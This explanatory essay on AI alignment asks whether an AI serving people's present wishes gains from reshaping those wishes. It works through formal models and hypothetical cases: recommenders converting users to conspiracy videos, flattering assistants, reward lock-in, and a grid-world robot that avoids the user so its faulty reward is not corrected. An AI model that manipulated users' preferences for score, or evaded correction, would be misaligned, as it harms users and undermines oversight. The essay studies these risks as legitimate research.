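# Can an AI that serves people's present wishes reshape those wishes and then satisfy them?

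## What is the objection to an AI that serves present wishes?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of the people they serve. Nobody can program values directly, so researchers usually work with people's preferences instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this the dominant practice in the field. It describes the rule for a system with one user as maximising the satisfaction of that user's preferences. The simplest way to follow the rule is to take the preferences as they stand. A person's present wishes are what the person wants now, judging by what they say, ask for or choose. An AI's target is the set of wishes used to judge whether it has acted successfully. An assistant whose target is present wishes books the flight a traveller asks for, without considering whether a wiser traveller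 would take the train.

One advantage of serving present wishes is that people give evidence of them when they make requests, click, buy and complain. That evidence is sometimes misleading. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) notes that people misreport what they want and that the phrasing of a question can shift the answer. It also cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without normative assumptions, an observer cannot learn from behaviour both what a person prefers and how rational the person is. But an assistant at least has a traveller's request to work from, whereas it would have to guess what she would want after a year of informed reflection. She can also correct the assistant. If it books the wrong flight, she says so, and her complaint becomes the new instruction.

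When an AI serves a person's present wishes, no one else decides what is good for her. In the Foundation for Economic Education's *The Case for Freedom*, the economist Friedrich Hayek defended individual liberty chiefly on the ground that none of us knows most of the things on which our welfare depends. He thought there would be little case for liberty if people could know their future wants and everything that bears on their present wishes. An expert or a machine would need knowledge that, in Hayek's view, nobody has in order to override a request for the sake of someone's real good.

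### The argument in steps

The trouble starts with the word "present". Present wishes do not stay put, and one of the things that can move them is the assistant. Set out in full, the objection runs:

1. What the AI does affects what the person wants.
2. The measure of the AI's success is the person's wishes as they stand after that effect.
3. Some wishes cost less to satisfy than others.
4. So changing what the person wants is a route to success, alongside supplying what the person wanted to begin with.

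Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her make good use of her free evenings. She wants to learn the cello, but it is hard, and most evenings she says she is frustrated. The assistant could look for better lessons. It could also mix in more and more short, pleasant videos until, after a few months, videos are what she asks for. It could then give her exactly what she wants every evening, and a reviewer who compared her requests with what she received would find a closer match than if the assistant had patiently taught her the cello.

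The assistant failed her at the start, when she still wanted the cello and got videos. Those evenings count against it, but many more follow in which she wants videos and gets them. Whether the later evenings outweigh the early failures depends on how many future steps the system takes into account, which can be calculated exactly in a formal model.

*Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a short forum post on AI control, states the conclusion without hedging. Drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda can give a human almost any set of values, so an AI with the task "satisfy human preferences" and the power to change humans will change them. The post describes the scoring rule behind this failure, which one can write as

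R = the sum, over every goal u in a set U, of [the person agrees to pursue u] × (how well the world does on u),

where the bracket equals 1 if the person agrees and 0 if not. The highest score comes from getting the person to agree to whichever goal is easiest to push to a high value.

Suppose the formula gives the cello goal a maximum score of 5 and the video goal a maximum of 4, on scales the designers chose more or less arbitrarily. If nothing the AI does can change which goal she holds, multiplying every video score by ten has no effect. She wants the cello, so the video term is zero and the lessons continue. But if the AI can change her goal, the same multiplication makes converting her worth 40, compared with 5 for serving the goal she has now. When such a rescaling changes a system's plans, its score depends on steering her, and the post proposes this sensitivity as a warning sign.

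The post then identifies a gap in its own proposal. The test catches an AI that would turn people into "engineered fanatics" devoted to one particular goal, but misses one that would turn them into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests. Yes-men are useful under nearly any scoring, so rescaling the goals doesn't change the AI's plan and the test doesn't detect it. This is the more awkward case for an assistant that serves present wishes, because the easiest wish to satisfy may be one like the woman with the free evenings wanting whatever the assistant proposes next. The post offers no evidence that any existing system does this, and its examples of influence are extreme. It describes what follows if the power to change people has no limit.

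### Ability, incentive and accident

The numbered argument supports only the claim that an AI serving people's present wishes could reshape those wishes and then satisfy them. It doesn't show whether a given system will do so. People discussing the subject often conflate three claims that need different evidence.

An AI has the ability to change wishes if its actions can alter what a person wants. This depends on the system and the person, and teachers, friends and advertisers have the same ability. An AI's target creates an incentive to influence if every best way of meeting it changes the person's wishes from what they would otherwise have been. This incentive requires the ability, because a system that cannot change anyone's wishes has no plan that would change them. It does not require a motive, because training by trial and error can strengthen whatever behaviour happened to score well,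 even if nothing inside the system represents the user's wishes.

Wishes can also change by accident, in ways that don't raise the score. Franklin and colleagues expect this to happen often, because preferences depend on what people do, what they are able to do, and the environment in which they choose. People act on their preferences but also come to like what they have been doing, so anything that changes behaviour is liable to change preferences too. Franklin and colleagues therefore reject a defence offered by practitioners of "nudging", who arrange choices to steer people without forbidding anything and say that they influence only behaviour. An assistant that moves the cello practice to six in the morning may turn a night owl into an early riser, even if she is no easier to satisfy as an early riser and the change does nothing for the score.

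If people's tastes shift after a month of using a system, the system may be able to change them, but the shift could be accidental. To show that the system has an incentive to change tastes, one has to show that it does better by its own measure because they shifted. An accidental effect calls for monitoring and perhaps a warning, but an incentive will keep producing new forms of the same behaviour until someone changes the target or limits what the system can do.

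### What "easiest" could mean

People often summarize the objection as the claim that present wishes are the easiest wishes for an influential AI to change. That claim may be true on one reading and false on another.

"Easiest" can mean that a wish takes the least effort or the fewest conversations to change. Unformed wishes are the obvious candidates. Someone who has never thought about what to do with a free evening is easier to steer than someone who has played the cello for ten years.

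An AI that reshapes people's wishes may favor the wishes that soonest raise its score for satisfying them. A craving for the next video raises that score tonight, whereas a taste for chamber music may take years to justify the effort of instilling it. If the system plans only a few steps ahead, or its training rewards the user's rating of the last reply, it benefits only from changes that raise its score quickly.

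It can also mean hardest to notice. If a large change happens in small steps, the person may never have a clear moment to object, and by the time she looks back, she is judging with the altered wishes. This reading weakens the proposal's appeal most, because her power to correct the assistant is of little use against a change she does not see.

The effort needed to change a wish, the time the change takes and how easily the person notices it can vary separately. A heavy-handed plug for one brand of headphones takes little effort and works at once, but anyone can spot it. Slowly narrowing someone's ambitions may take great effort and many months, and she may still not notice. A wish that is easy to change is also not necessarily easy to satisfy, and the third step of the argument concerns ease of satisfaction. Reshaping a wish is attractive only when changing it and satisfying the new one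 together take less effort than satisfying the old one.

### When changing a wish is manipulation

Reshaping means changing what a person wants, rather than what they believe, choose or see on a screen. If the traveller learns that her airline has gone bankrupt and asks for a train ticket instead, her beliefs and her request have changed, but she still wants to reach Lisbon. Franklin and colleagues draw the same distinction between states of mind about how the world ought to be and those about how it is. The difference is hard to see from outside, because an assistant receives only a new request in either case.

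Reshaping people's wishes is often harmless or even beneficial, as when a good music teacher develops a student's taste. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish preference change in general from permissible change, and both from manipulation. They also point out that people have wishes about how their preferences change. Someone may be glad to acquire a taste through study but appalled to acquire the same taste through a subliminal cue or an addiction.

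Writers on manipulation largely agree on examples of it but dispute what unites them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics Irving might use to get Tonya to do one thing rather than another: nagging her, playing up something she fears about the alternative, letting her know that he will sulk, or making her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, first describes manipulation broadly as getting someone to do what they were not at first inclined to do. That description alone would also cover persuading someone with a sound argument or a pay rise. *Manipulation and Influence*, a university thesis, discusses narrower accounts on which manipulation bypasses or subverts reason, works by pressure, or is a kind of trickery. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential.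 On that account, the manipulator tries to get someone to violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. The essay grants that this account avoids counterexamples that seriously weakened rival definitions, but argues that it still fails.

The choice of definition matters for AI. A trickster, in this sense, needs some view about which beliefs and desires are in order. A recommendation algorithm probably has no such view, and if it has none, nothing it does to its users is trickery, however it affects them. Defining manipulation as bypassing reason avoids that result but misses other cases. A salesman who pretends to share a customer's hobby relies on the customer to draw the inference, and Irving's nagging does not depend on a gap in Tonya's reasoning. In a sense wide enough for these cases, manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement.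 Whoever or whatever exerts the influence need not intend it, but the definition does require a view of when judgement is working properly, and whether the person's own verdict can supply that view is a hard question.

So the numbered argument alone does not show that an AI has manipulated anyone. An assistant could reach the same high score by openly persuading the woman, with good reasons, to want an easier instrument. The objection to the target is that persuading her this way scores no higher than manipulating her.

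### An older quarrel about created wants

Economists debated much the same argument long before anyone could apply it to AI. In *The Affluent Society*, first published in 1958, John Kenneth Galbraith (1998) attacked economists for taking consumers' wants as given and counting whatever satisfied them as a gain. He thought even a strange want could be worth satisfying. If demons filled a man each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, it would be right to applaud the effort to find him some. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith's principle was that "one cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants."

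He thought that production in rich countries creates the wants it satisfies, which he called the dependence effect. It does this passively, because people want what their neighbours have, and actively, through advertising, which he estimated at about $110 billion in the United States in 1987. He argued that we therefore can no longer assume people are better off when production is higher, because they may simply want more and be supplied with more. He compared the economists to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full.

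Hayek replied in 1961, in an article reprinted in the Mises Institute's *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agreed that, beyond food, shelter and sex, people learn to want nearly everything by seeing others enjoy it, but he denied that this makes the wants unimportant. If wants were unimportant because supply created them, he argued, literature would be unimportant too. Nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had written any. His own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him, and schools set out to instil such tastes.

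Galbraith wrote that wants "depend on" production, and Hayek also accused him of exploiting the phrase's suggestion that producers determine those wants. Hayek argued that every producer would like to determine what customers want, but rivals, neighbours and many other influences also affect customers, who still choose among the offers. He thought that even someone under pressure from a single producer would soon be influenced more by other people's example. But he conceded that if a producer really could determine at will what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

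The literature example seems decisive against inferring that a want is worthless because someone created it, and critics of AI should not make that inference either. Someone who discovers the cello through an AI assistant may owe it one of the best things in her life. Part of Galbraith's own case fails with that inference. He argued that wants which advertising can create are not very urgent, since a hungry man needs no one to tell him about food and only people who do not already know what they want are open to persuasion. But a nineteen-year-old student who does not know which career she wants is open to persuasion on something that matters a great deal.

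His narrower claim still holds. Satisfying a want that the supplier also created is not, on its own, evidence that the supplier has done anyone any good. Readers of Austen can give reasons for valuing her novels beyond having come to want them. A music teacher and a slot-machine maker could have equally satisfied customers, so telling them apart requires looking at how the want arose or what life with it is like. A target made up of present wishes covers only whether those wishes are satisfied.

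Hayek's factual claim applies less securely to AI than his logical one. His advertiser put one message before a mass of consumers and competed with every other advertiser for their attention. An AI assistant can talk to one person at a time, read each reply and adjust what it says next, so it is closer to the kind of producer he said did not exist. Experiments are needed to show how close. The counterweights he listed still exist in the form of rival assistants and the example of friends and neighbours, but that example protects a person less if those friends and neighbours all consult the same assistant.

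## When does an AI gain from changing the wishes it serves?

Even if an AI assistant had the power over people's wishes that Hayek said producers lack, it would not always gain by using it. Whether it gains depends on what it must give up to change those wishes and how long it benefits afterward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model for working this out.

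### A decision problem with a changeable person in it

They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state, such as a particular user looking at a particular page, and the agent takes an action, such as recommending a video. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives each step a number that depends on the state, the action and the next state. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward.

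The reward function in this standard model never changes, so if it represents what a person wants, her wants never change either. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. The person has a cognitive state, written θ (theta), which can change from one step to the next, and each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition function now covers the person as well as the world, so the AI's action affects both what happens next and which reward function the person will use to judge it.

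Any of these reward functions can rate any step, including steps at which the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober man can rate the drinks he will order at midnight differently from how he will rate them when he orders them. One could instead keep a single reward function and treat the cognitive state, θ, as part of the state. Carroll and colleagues reply that the most natural reading of this approach is to score each step by the wishes held at that step, which uses notation to settle the disputed question of which wishes should count.

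That choice is the moment-by-moment target. Written out, the AI's score for a whole course of events is

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), added up over the steps t = 0, 1, …, H − 1.

Here t numbers the steps and H is the horizon, the number of steps that count. The state at step t is sₜ, the AI's action is aₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that results. The cognitive state at that step is θₜ, so R_θₜ is the rating the person would give as she is at that moment. Where chance plays a part, the AI maximises the expected value of the sum. The small t on θ lets the objection in, because the AI's earlier actions help determine which ratings apply later. (A starting-wishes target would use θ₀ at every step, and an end-wishes target the last θ.)

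Carroll and colleagues argue that some recommender systems already have a target much like this one. Engineers who train a recommender by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, usually reward engagement, such as clicks. Each click reflects the user's wishes at that moment.

In the model, a person's cognitive state θ includes their wishes and anything else in them that affects the ratings, such as beliefs, moods and hunger. A change in θ therefore does not always mean that the person's wishes have been reshaped. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a man who turns down breakfast because he has just eaten it has changed his preferences, but they point out that current methods of learning rewards from people do not distinguish such changes from changes in preferences.

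### What counts as an incentive

To say that an AI changed someone, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues imagine an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. People change anyway, and the probabilities of the various sequences of cognitive states under inaction make up the no-AI baseline. A policy influences the person if it produces different probabilities. A target creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy does so:

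P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1 | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1 | inaction), for every optimal policy π*.

P stands for probability, and the bar means "given that the AI follows this policy".

The definition is demanding because it requires every optimal policy to change the person. If one optimal policy leaves her as she would have been, there is no incentive by this definition, even if a dozen others would transform her. A trained system could still end up with one of those dozen.

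In other respects the definition is very broad, because any departure from the baseline counts, however small or welcome. A tutor whose best lessons give a pupil a taste for algebra therefore has an incentive to influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for governing how AI systems shift people's preferences, also compares the AI's policy with a baseline. But it treats preference change as natural and is concerned with large or rapid shifts that the system drives, so it considers how far and how fast preferences move.

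The change also doesn't have to improve the AI's score. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an AI whose only goal is to act as randomly as possible. If its random behaviour happens to alter people, they count this as an incentive to influence, although the AI gains nothing from it. They contrast this with a narrower definition from earlier work by Tom Everitt and others, under which, roughly, an AI has such an incentive only if being able to set the person's cognitive states directly could change its score. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because they don't think we can assume side effects are harmless.

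Using one name for both accidental changes to a person's wishes and changes the AI gains from is reasonable if the aim is to protect users from every kind of harm, but it doesn't separate the two. A simple test is whether the same behaviour would still score as well if the person's wishes had stayed fixed.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Bob uses a video service whose AI can do one of two things at each step: show him conspiracy videos or do nothing. In his natural state, he rates being shown them at −100. Being shown them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further push at +100. If the AI then does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. Natural Bob rates inaction at +10, and converted Bob rates it at −100. (These two figures come from a twin example in the same paper, about a personal trainer, which Carroll and colleagues call mathematically indistinguishable from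 Bob's.)

Natural Bob would want the AI to withhold the videos even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob would want it to show them even if he stopped believing. No policy is optimal by both sets of ratings. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that what the AI ought to do is undetermined until someone decides whose ratings count.

The moment-by-moment target decides it by taking each rating from whichever Bob is there at the time. The first push meets natural Bob and scores −100. Every later push meets converted Bob and scores +100. So pushing at every one of H steps scores

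−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200,

while doing nothing scores 10H. Mixed plans can be set aside. Each step of delay before the first push gives up 100 and gets 10, and stopping partway leaves converted Bob rating the inaction at −100.

| Horizon (steps) | Do nothing throughout | Push at every step | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | Do nothing |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | Push |
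| 10 | 100 | 800 | Push |

Pushing scores higher than inaction when 100H − 200 > 10H, which means H > 200/90, or about 2.2. Because H is a whole number of steps, the AI starts to gain at a horizon of three, as Carroll and colleagues also report. (A table in their appendix lists Bob's case as one in which influence is optimal at every horizon. That must be a mistake, because at a horizon of one, influence scores −100 and inaction scores +10.) The threshold would be three steps for any rating of inaction from 0 to 33.

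If Bob's wishes were held fixed in their natural state, ten pushes would score −1,000 instead of +800. The whole gain comes from changing his wishes, so his case passes the narrow test as well as the broad one.

More generally, if the first push scores −c, each later push scores g and inaction scores b per step, then pushing wins once H > (g + c)/(g − b), provided g is larger than b. If natural Bob detested the videos ten times as much and rated the first one at −1,000, the threshold would rise from three steps to thirteen. A stronger objection delays the point at which converting him becomes optimal, but no finite objection removes it. It would disappear if converted Bob were no easier to please than natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues mention a variant in which converted Bob rates everything at −100, and there influence never becomes optimal, however long the horizon.

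### When a long enough horizon guarantees influence

Their Theorem 1 extends the reasoning beyond Bob. It applies to problems with finitely many states and actions that satisfy these conditions:

- The person has exactly two possible cognitive states, an original one and an altered one, and begins in the original.
- Chance plays no part: the same action in the same circumstances always has the same result.
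- She becomes altered only if the AI takes a particular influence action in a particular state of the world, which the AI is able to reach.
- Once altered, she cannot change back.
- After the change, some policy earns a higher average reward per step, by her altered wishes, than any policy that leaves her unaltered can earn by her original wishes.

The averages in the last condition run over an unlimited future. In symbols, with r̄ for average reward per step, the condition is

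r̄(after the change) − r̄(best without the change) > ε

for some positive number ε. Given all this, the moment-by-moment target creates an incentive to influence whenever the horizon is long enough.

This is because the AI gives up a fixed amount of reward to change her, while the benefit keeps growing. It gives up that reward during the steps it needs to reach the right state and take the influence action, and from then on it gains more than ε per step on average. If the AI gave up 5,000 points and then gained 2 extra points a step, it would break even after 2,500 steps. The rest of the proof shows that a single horizon is long enough to beat every policy that leaves her alone, because a finite problem has only finitely many such policies.

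Bob is not covered, since he reverts when the videos stop. If his conversion were permanent, he would be covered, with an average of 100 after the change and 10 before it. The totals in the table would stay the same, because under the best plan the AI never stops pushing the videos.

The theorem's conclusion depends mainly on the condition about average reward. This condition is an exact version of the third step in the original argument, that some wishes are easier to satisfy than others, and the theorem assumes it. Whether an AI can move real people into a state in which they are lastingly easier to satisfy is an empirical question about people. The theorem also doesn't specify how long "long enough" is, so it could mean three steps or three million.

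An AI can gain more easily from changing a person's wishes if the change is irreversible. If she drifts back to her old wishes, the AI has to change them again, taking a loss each time, and the benefit may never make up for those losses. Bob's case shows that the AI can still gain from a reversible change when maintaining it involves no loss. Carroll and colleagues prove the result only for two cognitive states. Real people have far more, and the reasoning would probably apply to any state that the AI could bring about and maintain.

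### Why a short horizon is not a cure

At a horizon of two, the AI leaves Bob alone, but a short horizon does not always prevent influence. Before 2024, some researchers had recommended that designers keep AI systems short-sighted. Others had produced examples in which a system that counts only a single step still does best by influencing people, and one had suggested that lengthening the horizon removes certain kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by pointing out that the horizon affects influence in three different ways.

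Training on short episodes limits what a system can discover. If changing someone takes at least twenty steps, a system that trains on ten-step episodes can never carry out the change, so training cannot reinforce it. This also blocks welcome influence, such as teaching somebody a difficult idea.

The number of steps the AI counts also limits which changes are worthwhile. It can convert Bob in one step, but if it counts fewer than three steps, the gain doesn't make up for the loss from converting him.

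The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, in that a short horizon can hide harm. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with clickbait. A user in a normal frame of mind responds better to a sensational headline than to ordinary news. But the headline disappoints her, she grows disillusioned with the recommendations, and the system's later rewards fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a normal user rates clickbait at 10 and news at 6, and a disillusioned user rates news at 2. A system that counts only one step picks clickbait. A system that counts two steps starts with news, because news followed by clickbait scores 16, while clickbait followed by news scores 12.

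The system still ends with clickbait, because the resulting disillusionment comes after the last step that counts. The optimal policy in the paper also shows news until the final step, then clickbait. If the system instead replans at every step and always looks at least two steps ahead, it never reaches a final step and shows news throughout. So "horizon" can mean the length of an episode or how far ahead the system plans, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other.

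Clickbait, however, is a poor match for the objection to present wishes. At a horizon of one, the headline would score just as well if the user's trust were frozen, because the click comes before the disillusionment. The system gains from the click but not from the change in her. Her wishes may not have changed at all, since she may still want good reporting as much as ever but no longer expect it from this source. The example counts as an incentive to influence because the 2024 definition includes side effects, and because Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as "inaction", a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

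What clickbait does establish is that a short-sighted system can be bad for its users. Under the moment-by-moment target, a system that truly counts one step cannot profit by changing a wish and then satisfying it, since the satisfying happens at a later step. (Under an end-wishes target one step is enough, because the altered person does the rating.)

It can be hard to tell whether a system optimises only for its next step. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that choose each video by predicting a long-run result, such as how long the user will go on watching in that session, as YouTube did in 2016. Each time engineers retrain such a system on new data, it gets better at producing the long-run result, even though it looks short-sighted because it picks the video with the best prediction without planning what to show afterwards. The first version learns how long sessions last after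 each video, given what that version tends to show next. The second version favours the videos that led to long sessions, and its data are used to train the third. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining eventually produces the same behaviour as full long-horizon training.

If so, Bob's arithmetic applies to a system that nobody designed to plan ahead. Carroll and colleagues give substantial caveats: good predictions of this kind are hard to get, users and videos keep changing, and real services filter and reorder what the predictor selects. They say nobody has yet studied how much these factors weaken the effect in practice.

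Deliberately lengthening the horizon has its own risks. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues, citing a 2019 talk, report that the test succeeded. They also raise the hypothetical concern that a horizon long enough to penalize clickbait for losing users' trust could reward the system for making users form habits.

There may be no single horizon beyond which influence is always the better plan. In one example constructed by Carroll and colleagues, influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and takes hold only after the second. It then earns 9 points, then 8, then 7, and eventually goes negative, while leaving the person alone earns a steady 1 point a step. Influence is the better plan only at horizons from 6 to 15. An engineer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive at either, and could easily assume there was none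 in between. Carroll and colleagues also build a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and no even one, though they call it contrived and expect most real cases to be simpler.

### Adding up the ratings of different selves

The totals in Bob's table add natural Bob's −100 to converted Bob's +100 as if both used the same scale. If converted Bob's +100 were worth only 10 on natural Bob's scale, pushing would score 10H − 110, which is always less than the 10H from doing nothing. Multiplying one self's ratings by a constant can therefore create or remove the incentive to push. The forum post on engineered fanatics treated this kind of sensitivity to rescaling as a warning sign.

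We can predict what a system will do without knowing whether the two scales are comparable. A recommender adds up clicks, and it counts a convert's click the same as anyone else's. Comparability matters for judging whether the result is good for Bob. A defender of the moment-by-moment target could say that if the ratings are correct and on one scale, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, and the AI should make him one.

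Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes people's welfare at different times can be compared and added, which philosophers and economists dispute, and that someone has measured it accurately. They also consider whether natural Bob, if he really objects, should set his disapproval high enough to outweigh any number of later videos. But converted Bob could then raise his approval to match, and the two could keep responding to each other this way indefinitely.

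Another example from Carroll and colleagues raises a stronger objection to the target. The person's original self rates inaction at 5 and the AI's influence at 0. The altered self rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The AI might be an assistant that flatters a man into a good mood, in which he rates everything 20 points higher, though in either mood he would rather it didn't flatter him. Over ten steps, leaving him alone scores 50, while flattering him for nine steps and stopping at the last scores 185. So the target favours a course of action that the man rejects in both moods. Carroll and colleagues grant that someone might see this as a reason to cheer him up anyway, but they think the AI should respect a preference that all his selves share. That seems right if he has only become more generous in his ratings, but the case is harder if the higher ratings reflect a happier life.

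These results all describe optimal policies, which training may not find. The model also assumes that the person's reward functions, and the ways she can change, are known from the start. A real system has to discover them by trial and error. To learn that converting Bob increases total reward, it has to try an action that scores −100 and then repeat it. A system that learned only from the first result would not try again. But training can also settle on influence that is not optimal, if that is the first strategy it finds that works tolerably well. Carroll and colleagues present their examples as proofs that such failures can exist, and they call for studies in more realistic settings with real human data.

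The wish the AI favours need not be worse than the one it replaces. In a parallel example to Bob's, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. Her AI trainer can do nothing or nudge her to work out. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she is exercising, she is glad of the nudges and rates them at +100. The ratings and the ways she changes match Bob's exactly, so at a horizon of three or more, an AI following the moment-by-moment target nudges Diana, just as it converts Bob. Many people would approve of the nudging but be horrified by the conversion.

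Carroll and colleagues conclude from this that no general rule based only on the model's structure could get both cases right. One could object that the model omits whatever makes the cases different, and that a fuller description would tell them apart. They reply that eliciting everything relevant from people would be very hard in practice. They also acknowledge that their reward functions cannot directly rate the change from one cognitive state to another, and so leave out people's wishes about how their own wishes change. Bob could be appalled at what the videos would do to him, and Diana could hope that someone will get her off the couch, yet both could give every step the same ratings.

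## Are present wishes easier to reshape than earlier, later or considered ones?

Whether present wishes are the easiest to reshape depends on what they are compared with. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well, even if that means refusing her later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order her fast food. An assistant that serves her present wishes places the order. One that serves her starting wishes refuses, because that is what she wanted before it began to act. One that serves her end wishes does whatever she will approve of when she looks back on the whole period. Her considered wishes, meaning what she would want after informed reflection, might favour either the diet or worrying less about food.

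An AI could score well on any of these targets without serving Alice any better, but it would have to change something different in each case.

| Target | What the AI must change | How long the change must last | When the AI gains | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment-by-moment | The wishes the person acts on | Until later ratings make up for the early bad ones | When the new wishes are easier to satisfy and the horizon is long enough | An outsider who knows her earlier requests |
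| Starting wishes | The record of her first wishes, or later wishes that affect how well the AI meets the first ones | While someone makes the record, or for as long as the later wishes matter | When it can affect the record, or when her later wishes affect what she does | The person, if she now objects; perhaps nobody, if the AI has prevented a change |
| End wishes | The wishes she holds at the final judgement | Through the judgement | Whenever the altered person would rate the whole period higher, at any horizon | An outsider; seldom the person, who judges by her new wishes |
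| Considered wishes | The estimate of them, or the reflection behind it | As long as the estimate is in use | When its score depends on an estimate that it can affect | Someone able to check the estimate |

### Wishes at each moment

The case of Bob and the conspiracy videos covers most of the first row, but not who could notice the change. Bob is in a poor position to object because he now gets what he asks for. A friend who remembers what he used to watch could notice, and so could an auditor with his old requests, but neither could tell from the requests alone whether the AI had changed him.

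Some wishes are easier to change than others. *Constructive Alignment* reviews psychological research that separates passing urges from practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Hunger and arousal change what people find desirable in the moment, while values such as security and benevolence are fairly persistent. People also tend to like an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

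So Alice's craving at eleven at night is probably easier to shift than her wish to live to eighty. But both are present wishes. The objection is therefore stronger against an assistant that follows only her latest request than against one that also asks about her standing commitments.

### Wishes held at the start

Nobody can change what Alice wanted last January. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, base a design on a similar idea. Their worry is that an AI agent may raise its reward by interfering with whatever produces the reward, such as a computer program or a user's feedback, and neglect its task. The remedy, which they credit to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to judge future outcomes by its current reward function. When it plans at step k, it imagines how events might unfold and scores every imagined future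 with the reward function it has at step k. Instead of maximising

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

it maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ),

with both sums running over the later steps t = k + 1, …, m. Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, and Θ stands for the settings that fix the reward function. Only a subscript differs. But under the second formula the agent gets no credit for a future in which the reward function has become more generous, because the more generous function never scores anything.

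By natural Bob's ratings, pushing the videos scores worse than inaction at every horizon, so the direct reason to convert him is gone.

The agent's reward function can change, and the agent then plans by the new one. It therefore matters whether the agent anticipates such changes. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the robot's initial reward function is faulty and rewards rocks instead. Visiting the user corrects the fault, and standing on certain tiles flips the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1.

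An ordinary reward-maximising robot uses the tiles to set both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A robot that judges by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, leaves the tiles alone but avoids the user, because a corrected robot would stop collecting rocks. If the robot judges by its current reward function but plans as though that function will never change, it neither touches the tiles nor avoids the user.

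If a person's wishes replace the reward function, an assistant that foresees changes in Alice's wishes would try to prevent them. An assistant that ignores future changes would serve what she wants today and have no reason to alter or preserve those wishes. This second design is arguably what many people mean when they propose that an AI should do what we want now. Unlike the moment-by-moment target, it gives the AI no credit today for satisfying tomorrow's altered wishes. But it makes no provision for a change of mind. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent may act in ways that leave it unable to achieve a newly received objective. For instance, an assistant might give up a woman's place with her cello teacher in a week when she feels like watching videos.

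The guarantee also assumes, among other things, that the reward function is "private", meaning that it has no direct effect on the state of the world. Code inside a robot may meet that condition, but people's wishes fit it badly because people act on them. An AI can therefore use a person's later wishes to satisfy the earlier ones.

In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues describe a man who drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, and his situation's rating under his original wishes rises from −1 to 0. Once frightened, he rates the same situation at −5. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the example is implausible, but in it the AI has a direct reason to change what the man wants, even though only his original wishes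 are used to rate the result.

### Lock-in and the unhappy poet

An AI that judges by people's old wishes may also have a reason to stop them from changing. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives. His starting wishes favour conspiracy videos, so the AI keeps showing them, and if he returns to his natural state, it converts him again. Another example is Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. Before they start, the chatbot learns what he approves of. If he approves of unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot is likely to encourage them, although he might have come to question them.

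In another thought experiment from the paper, based on a cooking video game, two targets lead a robot to interfere in opposite ways. A human player and a robot make soup. Each serving takes three onions and one plate and earns 25 points. The player also gets up to one extra point for each onion or plate he delivers, depending on how much he likes that job, and doing a job makes him like it more. If he starts out liking only plates, a serving is worth 26 points to him, but it would be worth 28 to someone who liked only onions.

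The moment-by-moment target therefore gives the robot a reason to block the plates until he gives up and carries onions. The starting-wishes target gives it a reason to keep him away from onions, even when carrying one would raise the score, because a single onion would leave him liking both jobs equally and he might then deliver fewer plates.

Recording people's wishes again from time to time may not cure lock-in, because, as Carroll and colleagues argue, a person whose wishes the AI has held in place may repeat them. If somebody asks converted Bob every month, he will ask for more videos every month, and each record will be accurate even though the AI has kept him in that state. Frequent recording also brings back the original problem if the system's score counts what happens after the next record, because the AI can then gain by making next month's Bob easier to please.

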